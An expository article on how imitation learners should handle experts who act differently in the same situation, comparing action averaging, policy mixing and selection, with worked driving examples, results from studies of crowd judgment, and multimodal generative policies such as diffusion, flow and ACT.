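# Conflicting expert actions in imitation learning: when to select one action, when to average, and when the learner can beat every expert

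## Why do experts act differently in the same situation?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. For example, a person drives a car while a computer records the camera images and the steering, and a model is then trained to steer similarly when given similar images. The approach suits tasks that people find easier to do than to describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of judging how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

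*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as learning to act from the behavior of one or more proficient agents, called the expert. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) also counts rules of thumb and exact optimization programs as experts. Other papers call experts demonstrators, oracles or teachers. The word "expert" only identifies the source of the training actions, and some experts are fairly bad at the task.

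Large datasets usually have many contributors. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) reports that RoboTurk, a collection of robot demonstrations, drew on 54 people. Different people often act differently in nearly the same situation, and how a learner trained on all of them should handle those differences depends on why they arose.

### States, policies and behavioral cloning

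The state is the full situation, including the position and speed of every car, the grip of the road, and the driver's destination. The observation is the part of the state that the learner sees, such as one camera image. An action is what the learner does next, such as steering at a certain angle. A policy is a rule that assigns each observation an action, or a probability for each action. Each action changes the state, which produces a new observation, and this repeats for T steps.

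A reward is a number that scores a step, say meters of progress minus a penalty for a crash. The value of a state is the total reward expected from that state onward when the car follows a given policy. Basic imitation learning uses neither. The learner sees what the experts did but gets no score for how well it worked, which is much of why disagreement among experts is hard to settle.

Behavioral cloning, the simplest imitation learning method, treats each recorded observation and action as a worked example and adjusts the policy until its output matches the expert's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the two usual measures of mismatch. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the measure is the squared distance between the policy's angle and the expert's, which pulls the policy toward the mean when experts differ. For a short list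 of actions (left, straight, right), it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. This loss is 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 0.69 when p = 0.5. Both measures treat the expert's action as optimal.

### Drift, DAgger and human takeovers

Even with a single perfect expert, a cloned policy's mistakes can compound. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits, the chance of at least one error over T steps is roughly Tε. That error may carry the car somewhere the expert never went, where the policy has no examples and may go wrong at every remaining step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that the expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.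 More recordings of good driving may not help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the paper reports that extra laps by the human expert did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were all alike and none contained a recovery.

Their answer was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first clones the expert and then drives by itself. The expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner adds these pairs to the dataset, trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The bound on extra cost now grows with uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Where recovery is easy, u is small and the growth is linear in T. After 15 rounds of training in Super Tux Kart, the DAgger policy never fell off the track.

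People are poor at labeling steering for a car that does not respond to them. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human expert decide when to drive. The expert watches, takes the wheel when the car gets into an unsafe state, steers it back to safety without interruption and then returns control. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers enter the dataset. On a real car weaving between simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too small to prove much. Later papers still use the scheme. *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies it to a robot that folds clothes, and *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) applies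 it to a robot hand. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), the robot itself requests the takeover.

DAgger and its human-gated version fix drift, but they assume that every state has one right label. Two supervisors who take turns may give opposite labels for the same state, and further rounds of labeling then only add more of both.

### What counts as a conflict

Two experts are in conflict when they take clearly different actions under the same or nearly the same observation. Near matches must count because a continuous quantity takes any exact value with probability zero. If one driver's recording has the car ahead at 20.00 meters and another's has it at 20.03, a search for identical observations would miss any conflict between them. The learner therefore needs a distance between observations, a threshold below which two observations count as the same situation, and a way to tell clearly different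 actions from slightly different ones.

Any count of conflicts in a dataset depends on the measure and thresholds used. *MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a study of simulated racing, compares laser scans by cosine similarity, which is 1 for scans of identical shape, and treats two scans as alike above 0.95. The method finds no conflicts at a threshold of 1, and at thresholds far below 0.95 it groups different situations together and the policy fails to learn. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) instead trains five copies of a policy on one person's demonstrations and treats a state as familiar if the copies agree there to within a threshold η. In a familiar state, a new demonstrator's action scores 1 − d/λ, with a minimum of zero, where d is its squared difference from the policy's prediction and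 λ is a second threshold. In an unfamiliar state any action scores 1, since there is nothing yet for it to contradict. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a coarser measure. It sorts states and actions into ten clusters each and calculates how often states in one cluster share the most common action cluster. The result ranges from 0.1 (no pattern) to 1 (full agreement).

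Conflicts between operators can make a robot perform worse. Gandhi and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put a square nut on a peg using one proficient operator's demonstrations, and it succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding more demonstrations from the same operator raised the rate to 54.3%. Adding demonstrations from the least compatible of the other operators instead lowered it to 27.3%. However, the operators also differed in skill, so the drop combines the effects of conflict and skill. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) proposes a way to separate them. If a dataset from weak operators must be four times as large as one from good operators to reach the same success rate, each weak demonstration is worth a quarter of a good one. Demonstrations in a half-and-half dataset should then be worth an average of 0.625 good ones, so the dataset should need to be 1.6 times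 as large. Any further increase needed is due to the mixing itself.

A learner can respond to a conflict in three ways. Action averaging outputs the numerical mean of the experts' actions. Policy mixing averages the experts' action probabilities and samples from the result, so each output is some expert's action. Selection chooses one expert's action for the observation, using a score, a value estimate or a vote. If one driver steers 10 degrees left and another 10 degrees right, averaging goes straight ahead, mixing goes left half the time and right the other half, and selection goes, say, left every time. DAgger has an optional formula for sharing control while it collects data, βπ_expert + (1 − β)π_learner. Santana points out that this means choosing at random who acts, though it can be misread as an average of two actions.

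### Five causes of conflict

The experts may have found equally good alternatives. When a car has broken down in the middle lane of three, one driver may pass it on the left and another on the right, and both get by. Gandhi and colleagues saw the same with robot arms, where some people reached across the table and then down to a nut, and others down and then across, mostly without noticing that they had made a choice. Averaging left and right would steer the learner's car into the broken-down one. Selecting either side is safe and requires no score, as long as the car keeps to that side. A policy that keeps both options is better still if one side may later turn out to be blocked.

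Experts also act differently because they make random errors. Suppose two drivers both mean to hold the center of a straight lane, but one steers a degree too far left and the other a degree too far right. The mean of their actions is what both intended, and averaging over more drivers cancels more of the independent errors. Actions chosen from a list can't be averaged, but a vote can reduce random error in the same way. Beliaev and colleagues model an imperfect demonstrator as one who follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks at random. With four actions, one of them best, and ρ = 0.8, the demonstrator picks the best action with probability 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05. A vote among many such demonstrators almost always selects the best action, while policy mixing still selects a wrong one 15% of the time. It is better to remove large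 errors before averaging, since one driver who turns the wheel the wrong way can shift the mean badly.

Some experts act differently because they are skilled in different places. A taxi driver handles crowded city junctions well but merges timidly onto highways, and a truck driver does the reverse. A learner that selects the taxi driver's action in town and the truck driver's on the ramp would drive better than both. Averaging or mixing their actions would spoil the good one with the poor one in both places. To know who is better where, the learner needs a reward, a score, or an estimate of each person's skill in each state. Beliaev and colleagues try to estimate that skill from only a record of who gave which demonstration. Sun and colleagues found that their five racing experts crashed in different parts of the track, and that a policy trained on all five crashed less often than any of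 them. However, their experts were copies of one planner that reversed its steering at random, so the experiment is also partly a case of random error.

Skilled, careful experts can disagree because they have different goals. When a light turns yellow, a driver who is late speeds up, while a driver with a sleeping child in the back brakes. More data won't show which of them was right. Ranking their actions with a score requires someone to decide first how much risk a saved minute is worth, as Sun and colleagues do when they add a safety score and a speed score with equal weight. The right response is to make that decision openly and select actions accordingly, or to keep a separate policy for each goal and let the user choose which one applies. A compromise is sometimes reasonable, for example on how much distance to leave behind the car ahead, but half-braking at the yellow light would leave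 the car in the middle of the junction.

The last cause is information that the expert has and the learner lacks. Suppose an expert brakes because they know a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. On another day, with nobody there, the same expert drives on. The learner's camera shows the same van both times, so even a single expert can provide conflicting actions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) writes the expert's action as π(s, c), where c is a context hidden from the learner. Different values of c can call for different actions in what looks to the learner like the same situation. Selecting the better-informed action doesn't help if the learner cannot tell when it applies. The remedy is either to give the learner another sensor, a memory of earlier images or the planned route, or to restrict the expert to what the learner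 can see.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tried such a restriction in the driving simulator CARLA. Their original expert was a program that read the exact position and speed of every road user, including hidden ones. They removed road users outside the learner's view from the expert's inputs and made it slow down at night and in heavy rain. The expert still drove as well as before. With the same design and amount of data, the learner improved from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on a benchmark of long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on a benchmark of short ones. Gawas and colleagues report a similar result for assigning patients to physicians, where experts who planned under uncertainty produced better learners than experts with full information. DAgger's extra labels clearly improved mainly the learners trained on fully informed experts.

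Recordings alone seldom show why experts acted differently. If one driver swerves left and another swerves right, both choices may be equally good, or one driver may have made a mistake, wanted the exit on the left, or seen a car door open. Observing the same driver in the same situation several times helps separate some of these causes, because mistakes vary between repetitions while differences in skill and goals persist from day to day. If the conflict comes from missing information, it disappears once the learner receives the missing variable, but someone first has to guess which variable that is.

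## What does averaging do, and when is it the better choice?

An imitation learner can average its experts' actions even if nobody planned it, because the usual loss for continuous actions produces their mean. When actions are discrete, the usual loss instead produces a mixture of the experts' policies.

### What the two training losses produce

Suppose the data hold n recordings of the same observation, with actions a₁ to aₙ, and the policy must output a single number m. Squared-error training minimizes the sum of (aᵢ − m)². The derivative of that sum with respect to m is −2 times the sum of (aᵢ − m), which is zero when m = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n. The best output is therefore the mean of the demonstrated actions. The same result holds when A stands for an action picked at random from those that the experts take at observation o:

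E[(A − m)² | o] = Var(A | o) + (E[A | o] − m)²

The first term on the right is the spread of the experts' actions, which m does not affect. The second is zero only when m equals the conditional mean E[A | o], the average action given that observation. If an action has several components, such as steering and braking, the result applies to each separately. A larger network or more data only brings the policy closer to this mean. Real observations almost never repeat exactly, so in practice a network averages the actions recorded for similar ones.

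For a list of actions, the loss is −ln p, and researchers call its average over the data the cross-entropy. If action j occurs nⱼ times among the n recordings, training maximizes the sum of nⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is the probability that the policy gives to action j and all the πⱼ add up to 1. If the ratio nⱼ/πⱼ were higher for one action than for another, shifting a little probability toward the first would increase the sum. At the maximum the ratios are therefore equal, which means πⱼ = nⱼ/n. The policy reproduces the frequencies in the data. With several experts this gives

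π(a | o) = Σₖ wₖ(o) πₖ(a | o)

where πₖ is the policy of expert k and wₖ(o) is the share of the recordings at o that came from that expert. This is policy mixing, with weights that nobody chose. An expert who often drives through a certain junction dominates the mixture there, however good or bad their driving is.

The choice between the two losses determines whether the learner averages or mixes the experts' actions. A developer who divides the range of steering angles into bins, to treat steering as a list of actions, also switches from averaging to mixing.

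Squared error and cross-entropy favor very different policies when two drivers pass an obstacle on different sides. One steers 20 degrees left, the other 20 degrees right, and each contributes half of the recordings. If the policy outputs 0 degrees, its squared error is 400 on every recording. If it always outputs 20 degrees to one side, its error is zero on half of the recordings and 40² = 1,600 on the other half, an average of 800. Driving straight at the obstacle therefore has half the loss of always steering around it on one side. With cross-entropy over three bins (left, straight, right), the loss is ln 2 = 0.69 for a policy that goes left half the time and right half the time, ln 3 = 1.10 for one that gives each bin a third, and infinite for one that always goes straight.

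Cross-entropy training produces the mixture only if the policy can represent it. Some policies for continuous actions output a bell curve, and training fits its mean and spread. For the two drivers, the fitted curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 degrees. About 55% of the angles drawn from it lie within 15 degrees of straight ahead, where neither driver ever steered.

Mixing can also fail. Because the policy draws a new action at every step, it may start to the left and then switch to the right. If the camera image barely changes over five steps, the chance that all five draws fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of simulated driving, reports a related problem. A policy that could represent both left and right turns was sometimes inconsistent in complex city driving when it had no route to follow. Mixing also repeats each expert's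 mistakes as often as they occur in the data, and in a single decision it cannot score above the best expert.

Mixing can do badly even when every expert is excellent. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, study experts with different goals, where no policy could improve on any expert's result for one goal without doing worse on another. They prove that in some tasks, even with unlimited data, a policy cloned from the pooled data is worse on every goal than some other policy. The gap is at least 1/(3(1 − γ)), where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each reward is at most 1, so the gap is at least a third of the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). They give the example of one driver who values speed and another who values safety. A model trained on data from both is fast in some states and cautious in others, which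 serves neither aim.

### When the mean of good actions is a bad action

Suppose the car hits the obstacle whenever it steers less than 15 degrees to either side. Both experts get past, and so does a learner that picks one side at random and keeps to it. A learner that outputs the mean of their actions hits the obstacle every time.

Averaging good actions fails when their mean has a low reward, which can happen only if the good actions do not form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the good actions form a convex region, every weighted mean of them is also good. Otherwise, at least one pair of good actions has a bad action on the line between them. For a single number, such as a steering angle, "connected" and "convex" mean the same thing, but with two or more numbers, a region can be connected without being convex. For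 example, if a robot has to place a chair at a round table, the good positions form an unbroken ring, and their average is the middle of the table.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines data as multimodal when the demonstrated actions for an observation fall into a finite number of sets, or modes, with a distance greater than zero between any two of them. The conditional mean usually belongs to none of these sets. The paper's standard example is a robot arm that can reach the same point with different joint angles. If the arm has two links, each 1 meter long, and the target is 1.41 meters straight in front of the shoulder, one expert can reach it with the shoulder at +45 degrees and the elbow at −90, and another with the shoulder at −45 and the elbow at +90. Averaging their joint angles gives 0 and 0, which stretches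 the arm out straight and puts the hand 2 meters from the shoulder, 59 centimeters too far.

Whether the mean clears the obstacle also depends on the share of recordings from each side. If 70% of the recordings at the obstacle go left and 30% go right, the mean is 8 degrees left, and the car still hits it. The mean clears the obstacle only when at least 87.5% of the recordings go the same way, since 0.875 × 20 − 0.125 × 20 = 15. A policy trained on lopsided data may therefore look safe, then start hitting obstacles after someone adds good demonstrations from the less common side.

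Replacing squared error with absolute error changes the output from the mean to the median. In the 70/30 dataset the median is 20 degrees left, so the learner steers left with the majority and gets past the obstacle. This doesn't always work. If 40% of the drivers go left, 40% go right and 20% stop in front of the obstacle with the wheel straight, the median angle is 0, and a learner that copies the steering but not the braking drives into the obstacle.

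### How the cost of an error decides the matter

Jensen's inequality gives the general rule for when averaging is safe. A cost function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For any convex cost c, the cost of the mean action is at most the mean of the experts' costs:

c(Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ c(aᵢ)

where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The distance from one right answer is a convex cost, and so is the squared distance. Under either of them, the mean action costs no more, on average, than the action of an expert picked at random. Jensen's inequality does not guarantee that the mean beats the best expert.

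*Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017), a review of group decisions, illustrates the rule with four guesses at the height of a person who is 180 centimeters tall. The guesses are 178, 180, 182 and 192, so their mean is 183. The mean is off by 3 centimeters, while a guess picked at random is off by 4 on average. In squared error, the mean scores 9 and the random guess averages 38 (the review prints 37). The random guess does better under two losses that are not convex. The first is 1 for any answer more than 1 centimeter off and 0 otherwise. The mean scores 1 and the random guess averages 0.75, because one of the four guesses is exactly right. The second is the square root of the error, which grows more and more slowly as errors get larger. The mean scores 1.73 and the random guess averages 1.57.

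For squared error, the size of the advantage has an exact formula. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, but it holds for any set of numbers. Let y be the right action, aᵢ the action of expert i and ā the weighted mean of the actions. Write aᵢ − y as (aᵢ − ā) + (ā − y), square it and take the weighted sum over the experts. The cross term is 2(ā − y) Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ − ā), which is zero because the weighted deviations from a mean cancel. What remains can be rearranged as

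(ā − y)² = Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ − y)² − Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ − ā)²

The error of the mean equals the average error of the experts minus their spread around the mean, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. In the height example, the four guesses lie 5, 3, 1 and 9 centimeters from their mean. The ambiguity is (25 + 9 + 1 + 81)/4 = 29, so the error of the mean is 38 − 29 = 9, as before. For a given average error, the more the experts disagree, the smaller the error of the mean. If they all give the same answer, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

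We can calculate the ambiguity without knowing the right action. Since the left side of the formula can't be negative, the experts' average squared error must be at least as large as the ambiguity. So if experts disagree widely about a quantity with one right value, some of them must be far off, although we can't tell which ones from the ambiguity alone.

The formula also holds for the two drivers at the obstacle. Suppose that 20 degrees right is the correct angle. The experts' squared errors are then 0 and 1,600, an average of 800, the ambiguity is 400, and the mean's squared error is 400. Averaging has halved the experts' average error, yet the car hits the obstacle. Squared distance from one good angle is the wrong measure here because it falls as the car turns from the other good angle toward the obstacle.

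### Four drivers and one right angle

Averaging works well when there is one right action and the experts miss it at random. Suppose four drivers follow a curve that requires a certain steering angle. Their errors are independent, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 degrees (a variance of 16).

The mean of the four actions has the error (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/4. Because the errors are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, 64. Dividing the sum by 4 divides its variance by 16, so the expected squared error of the mean is 64/16 = 4. An expert picked at random has an expected squared error of 16, and so does policy mixing, because each of its outputs is one driver's action with that driver's whole error. Squared-error training therefore produces a learner that steers better than any of the four drivers, but cross-entropy training over fine steering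 bins does not, unless a further step changes how the policy picks its output.

Selection can do better still, but only with a lot of information. At every moment, a perfect selector takes the action of the driver closest to the right angle. Its expected squared error depends on the error distribution, which we assume is normal. With errors measured in standard deviations, let q(x) be the probability that a driver misses by more than x. All four miss by more than x with probability q(x)⁴. The expected smallest squared error is the integral of 2x q(x)⁴ from zero to infinity, which is 0.1207. Multiplying by the variance of 16 gives 1.93, about half the expected squared error of the mean.

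A real selector sometimes picks the wrong driver. The four expected squared errors total 64, so the three drivers who are not closest average (64 − 1.93)/3 = 20.69. If the selector picks the closest driver with probability p and otherwise picks at random among the other three, its expected squared error is 1.93p + 20.69(1 − p). This equals the mean's error of 4 when p = 16.69/18.76 = 0.89, so the selector has to be right about 89% of the time to match the mean. At 80% its error is 5.7, at 50% it is 11.3, and at 25%, which is pure guessing, it is 16 again. With only two drivers the selector also has to be right about 89% of the time, because the expected squared error is 8 for the mean, 5.8 for the closer driver and 26.2 for the other.

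Past performance can't provide that accuracy in this example, because the four drivers are equally good in the long run. Always following the same driver gives an error of 16, whichever one is chosen. To know which driver is closest at a given moment, the selector must almost know the correct angle already. Selection is easier when the experts differ in skill, or when a score can distinguish good actions from bad ones after the fact.

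### Shared bias and unequal experts

Averaging reduces random errors but leaves a shared bias unchanged. If all four drivers tend to steer 3 degrees too far to the left, the expected squared error of the mean is 3² + 4 = 13, against 25 for a random driver, so averaging now removes only about half of the error. With 100 such drivers the error would be 9.16, and adding more would never bring it below 9.

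Correlation between the errors has a similar effect. If every driver's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of n drivers is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With σ² = 16 and n = 4, this is 4 for independent errors and 10 for a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the variance stays above 8 however many drivers are averaged. A correlation of −0.2 lowers the variance for four drivers to 1.6, because when one driver misses to the left, another tends to miss to the right. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found in a general analysis that a group does best when its members' errors are as negatively correlated as possible. Adding a less skilled member can therefore be worthwhile if that member's errors differ from everyone else's.

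One source of correlation in a demonstration dataset is that each person contributes many recordings. Suppose that, of the variance of 16, 12 comes from habits that differ between drivers and 4 from errors that vary from moment to moment. If four drivers each record the same curve k times, the variance of the mean is 12/4 + 4/(4k). This is 4 with one recording each and stays above 3 however many times the same four people drive the curve. Recruiting more drivers would reduce it further.

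If the experts differ in accuracy, the mean should give more weight to the better ones. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the best weights for two people with independent, unbiased, normally distributed errors. Each weight is proportional to 1 divided by that person's error variance, and the same holds for larger groups. Suppose the best of the four drivers has an error variance of 4 and each of the others has 16. The best driver then gets a weight of 4/7 and the others get 1/7 each. The expected squared error is 16/7, or about 2.3, for the weighted mean, compared with (4 + 16 + 16 + 16)/16 = 3.25 for the plain mean and 4 for the best driver alone.

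In that example even the plain mean beats the best driver, but it would not if one driver were much better than the rest. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that, with two people, using the better one alone beats the plain average only if that person's error variance is less than a third of the other's. For n experts, of whom n − 1 are equally accurate, the same calculation requires the best expert's variance to be less than 1/(n + 1) of the others'. The best of four drivers would thus need a variance below 16/5 = 3.2. If it were 2, that driver alone would score 2 and the plain mean 3.1. The weighted mean would score 1.5, better than both.

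Choosing the best weights requires knowing the variances, and Bednarik and Schultze also calculated what happens when someone misjudges them. Suppose one driver has a variance of 16 and another has 8, but the learner thinks the first is one and a half times as accurate as the second. It then gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the result has a variance of 7.0, compared with 5.3 for the correct weights and 6 for the plain mean. Trusting only the driver it believes is better would give a variance of 16. Wrong estimates of skill can therefore increase the variance much more under selection than under a weighted mean.

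Krogh and Vedelsby show that the best weight for an expert in an average is zero if the expert is too inaccurate or too similar to the others. With two unbiased experts, the less accurate one should get zero weight once the correlation between their errors reaches the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. For example, if one driver typically misses by 2 degrees and another by 4, the second driver should get zero weight when their errors have a correlation of 0.5 or more.

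### Choosing against averaging human judgments

Psychologists have compared averaging with selection for decades, mostly with numerical estimates such as distances, prices and economic forecasts. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* introduces bracketing, where two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If two drivers steer 3 and 5 degrees too far to the right, their mean is 4 degrees off, which equals their average error. If one steers 3 degrees too far to the left and the other 5 degrees too far to the right, their average error is still 4 degrees, but their mean is only 1 degree off. The mean of two estimates has a lower absolute error than the estimates have on average only when they bracket the truth, and otherwise the two errors are equal.

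The most detailed comparison is in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), which covers 40 datasets with about 31,700 estimates by nearly 1,400 people. For each question, it compares the mean of all the estimates with the estimates of the person who had the best record over all earlier questions and the person who had been closest on the previous question. The mean's error was 0.63 of the average person's error, compared with 0.75 for the person with the best record and 0.88 for the most recent winner. The mean beat the person with the best record in 27 of the 40 datasets, and the most recent winner in 35.

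A repeat of the comparison used about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists from 1969 to 2009. The mean scored 0.79, and the best recent forecaster 0.85. Past accuracy was a weak guide to future accuracy in this field. Of roughly 50 economists who forecast for the *Wall Street Journal*, the most accurate in the second half of 2005 ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation in the following half-year.

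Mannes and colleagues did better than either method by ranking the judges by their records and averaging only the best few. In the 40 datasets, the mean of the top seven scored 0.56, compared with 0.63 for the mean of everyone. Among the economists, the mean of the three with the best recent forecasts scored 0.75. To choose a small group like this, the learner only has to tell the better experts from the worse ones, which is much easier than finding the single best. The group also keeps most of the benefit of averaging, because the first few people contribute most of it. In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll describes asking students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a water bottle. The average error was $45 for one person, $35 for the mean of two and $30 for the mean of three.

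People tend to underrate averaging. Mannes and colleagues described a committee of five whose attendance forecasts for a film series were off by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, and asked 96 adults how far off the committee's mean forecast would be. Of these, 67 answered 30, which would be right only if the members always overestimated together or underestimated together. With independent, normally distributed errors, the answer is about 15. But the best member is off by only 10, so someone who knew for certain which member was best should ignore the other four. In another experiment, 80 students repeatedly decided which of 11 economists to rely on for a forecast of interest rates. Only 16 did better than they would have by always using the mean of all 11.

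Studies differ on how often selection beats averaging. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a weighted average is almost always better than selecting the best member, even when the members are biased, unless one can identify that member with certainty. *Diagnoses*, a study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that combining several doctors' diagnoses beat the best doctor in the group only when the doctors were about equally accurate. These results are compatible because a weighted average can give nearly all the weight to one outstanding person, whereas a rule that counts every doctor equally cannot. A diagnosis is also a choice from a list, and there is no useful midpoint between benign and malignant.

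The judgment studies apply to imitation learning only where the task resembles an estimate, with one right value and a penalty that rises steadily with distance from it. Holding a lane and matching the speed of the car ahead are tasks of this kind. In many other tasks, an action either works or fails. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* revisits an experiment in which 150 students guessed the dates of historical events and then saw other students' guesses. In about 70% of cases, they kept their own answer or adopted one adviser's. Their final answers were very close to the truth more often than the average of all the guesses was, although averaging had the smaller mean error because it avoided the worst misses. Choosing one answer makes sense when only a nearly correct answer is useful, as when a robot has to fit a key into a lock, though psychologists have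 usually treated the students' habit as a mistake.

Averaging can also fail badly when there is only one right answer, if many experts share the same mistake. The review simulates 30 people estimating dates. Half know the date to within about 0.1 units, and the other half guess about 1 unit too low. The mean of all 30 is off by 0.50 units, which hardly anyone in either group would guess. A neural network trained on many such groups, together with the true dates, was off by only 0.04 units, but it had to learn to rely on the higher cluster of guesses and disregard the lower one. Recordings of drivers rarely come with the right answers, so a learner that finds two clusters of steering angles cannot tell from the angles alone whether one cluster is wrong or both are good.

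## Can a policy keep rival actions apart, and does it need to?

A learner that finds two clusters of good steering angles must avoid the angles between them, but it doesn't need to know which cluster is better. To do this, the policy must represent both clusters for the same observation, pick one when it acts, and keep to it until the car has passed the obstacle. Researchers have developed several kinds of policy that can do this. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this ability mostly doesn't explain why the newest robot policies worked so well, although many researchers had thought it did.

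### How a policy represents several modes

A regression policy outputs one action and learns by minimizing squared or absolute error. A generative policy can output different actions for the same observation. The oldest such design is the mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop introduced in 1994 using the example of a robot arm that can reach one point in two ways. The network outputs several bell curves, each with a center, a width and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Training adjusts the curves so that their weighted sum gives the experts' actions a higher probability.

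Suppose the two drivers pass the obstacle at 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The best single bell curve is centered on the obstacle and has an average loss of 4.42. Two curves, one centered at each driver's angle and each weighted 0.5, have an average loss of 2.81, so training favors keeping their actions apart. The policy then either picks a curve at random according to the weights and draws an angle from it, or always uses the curve with the highest weight. The designer must choose the number of curves in advance.

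Behavior Transformers (Shafiullah et al., 2022) first group all the actions in the dataset into clusters. For each observation, the network gives every cluster a probability and predicts an offset from the cluster's center. If one center is at 20 degrees left and a driver steered 22 degrees left, the training target is that cluster plus an offset of 2 degrees. The policy thus chooses between distant actions by selecting a cluster, and it averages only within a cluster, where averaging is usually harmless.

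Implicit Behavioral Cloning, by Florence and colleagues (also 2022), uses a network that takes an observation and a candidate action and outputs a number called the energy. Training lowers the energy of the demonstrated action and raises that of random alternatives. At the obstacle, energy is low for actions that pass on either side and high for those in between. To act, the policy computes the energy of many candidate actions and picks the one with the lowest. This method can represent any number of rival actions, but the search takes time at every step.

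ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk. During training, an encoder network compresses the demonstrated chunk into a few numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder network reconstructs the chunk from the observation and the code. If the code marks the chunk as a pass on the left, the decoder doesn't have to average left and right. When the policy drives by itself, there is no demonstration to encode, so the code comes from a probability distribution called the prior.

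Diffusion and flow policies start from random numbers and turn them into an action in small steps. Flow training mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise z to get ta + (1 − t)z, where t is a time picked between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture, the time and the observation, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws a fresh z and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1, often in about ten steps. Diffusion policies work similarly but learn to remove noise.

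Each of these steps uses squared error, so the network still predicts an average, but the half-formed action is one of its inputs. Once that action leans left, the average is almost entirely over drivers who went left. If both drivers are equally common, an ideal flow maps every z above zero to 20 degrees on one side and every z below zero to 20 degrees on the other.

Predicting chunks makes any of these policies less likely to switch sides halfway, because all the steps in a chunk come from one draw. By the end of a chunk that goes left, the car is already left of center, and the next observation resembles those of drivers who went left. But the car doesn't react to anything new during the chunk. Datres and colleagues measured how this affects performance in Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline. A flow policy that predicted 30 steps scored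 0.808 out of 1 when it executed five of them before getting a new observation, and 0.615 when it executed all 30.

Generative policies keep modes apart when the data clearly contain them. In the Claw test, an image shows one or more toy shapes, and any point inside any shape is a correct answer. *Diffusion-2BC* reports that a regression policy's points were on average 4.02 units from the nearest shape, compared with 0.68 for a diffusion policy.

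### Why strong regularization erases modes

Policies with a latent code can lose their modes in training. The loss is the error of the reconstructed chunk plus β times a penalty D, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to each demonstration and the prior distribution. Without this penalty, the decoder might come to depend on codes that the prior never produces. But the penalty falls to zero when the two distributions are identical, and if the encoder gives every demonstration the same distribution of codes, the code contains no information about which way the driver went. The decoder then outputs a compromise between left and right again.

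Datres and colleagues prove a limit on β. Suppose an observation has K equally common modes, and the decoder may land in the wrong one with probability at most ρ. The code must then carry at least

b = ln K − H(ρ) − ρ ln(K − 1)

units of information about the action, where H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ). For two modes and ρ = 0.1, b is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The penalty D is always at least as large as the information in the code, so D ≥ b. Training can also fall back on ignoring the code. That makes D zero and leaves some reconstruction error C. The best solution can't have a higher total loss than this fallback, so βD ≤ C. Together the two inequalities give β ≤ C/b. Above that value, the solution with the lowest loss can't keep the modes apart to the required accuracy.

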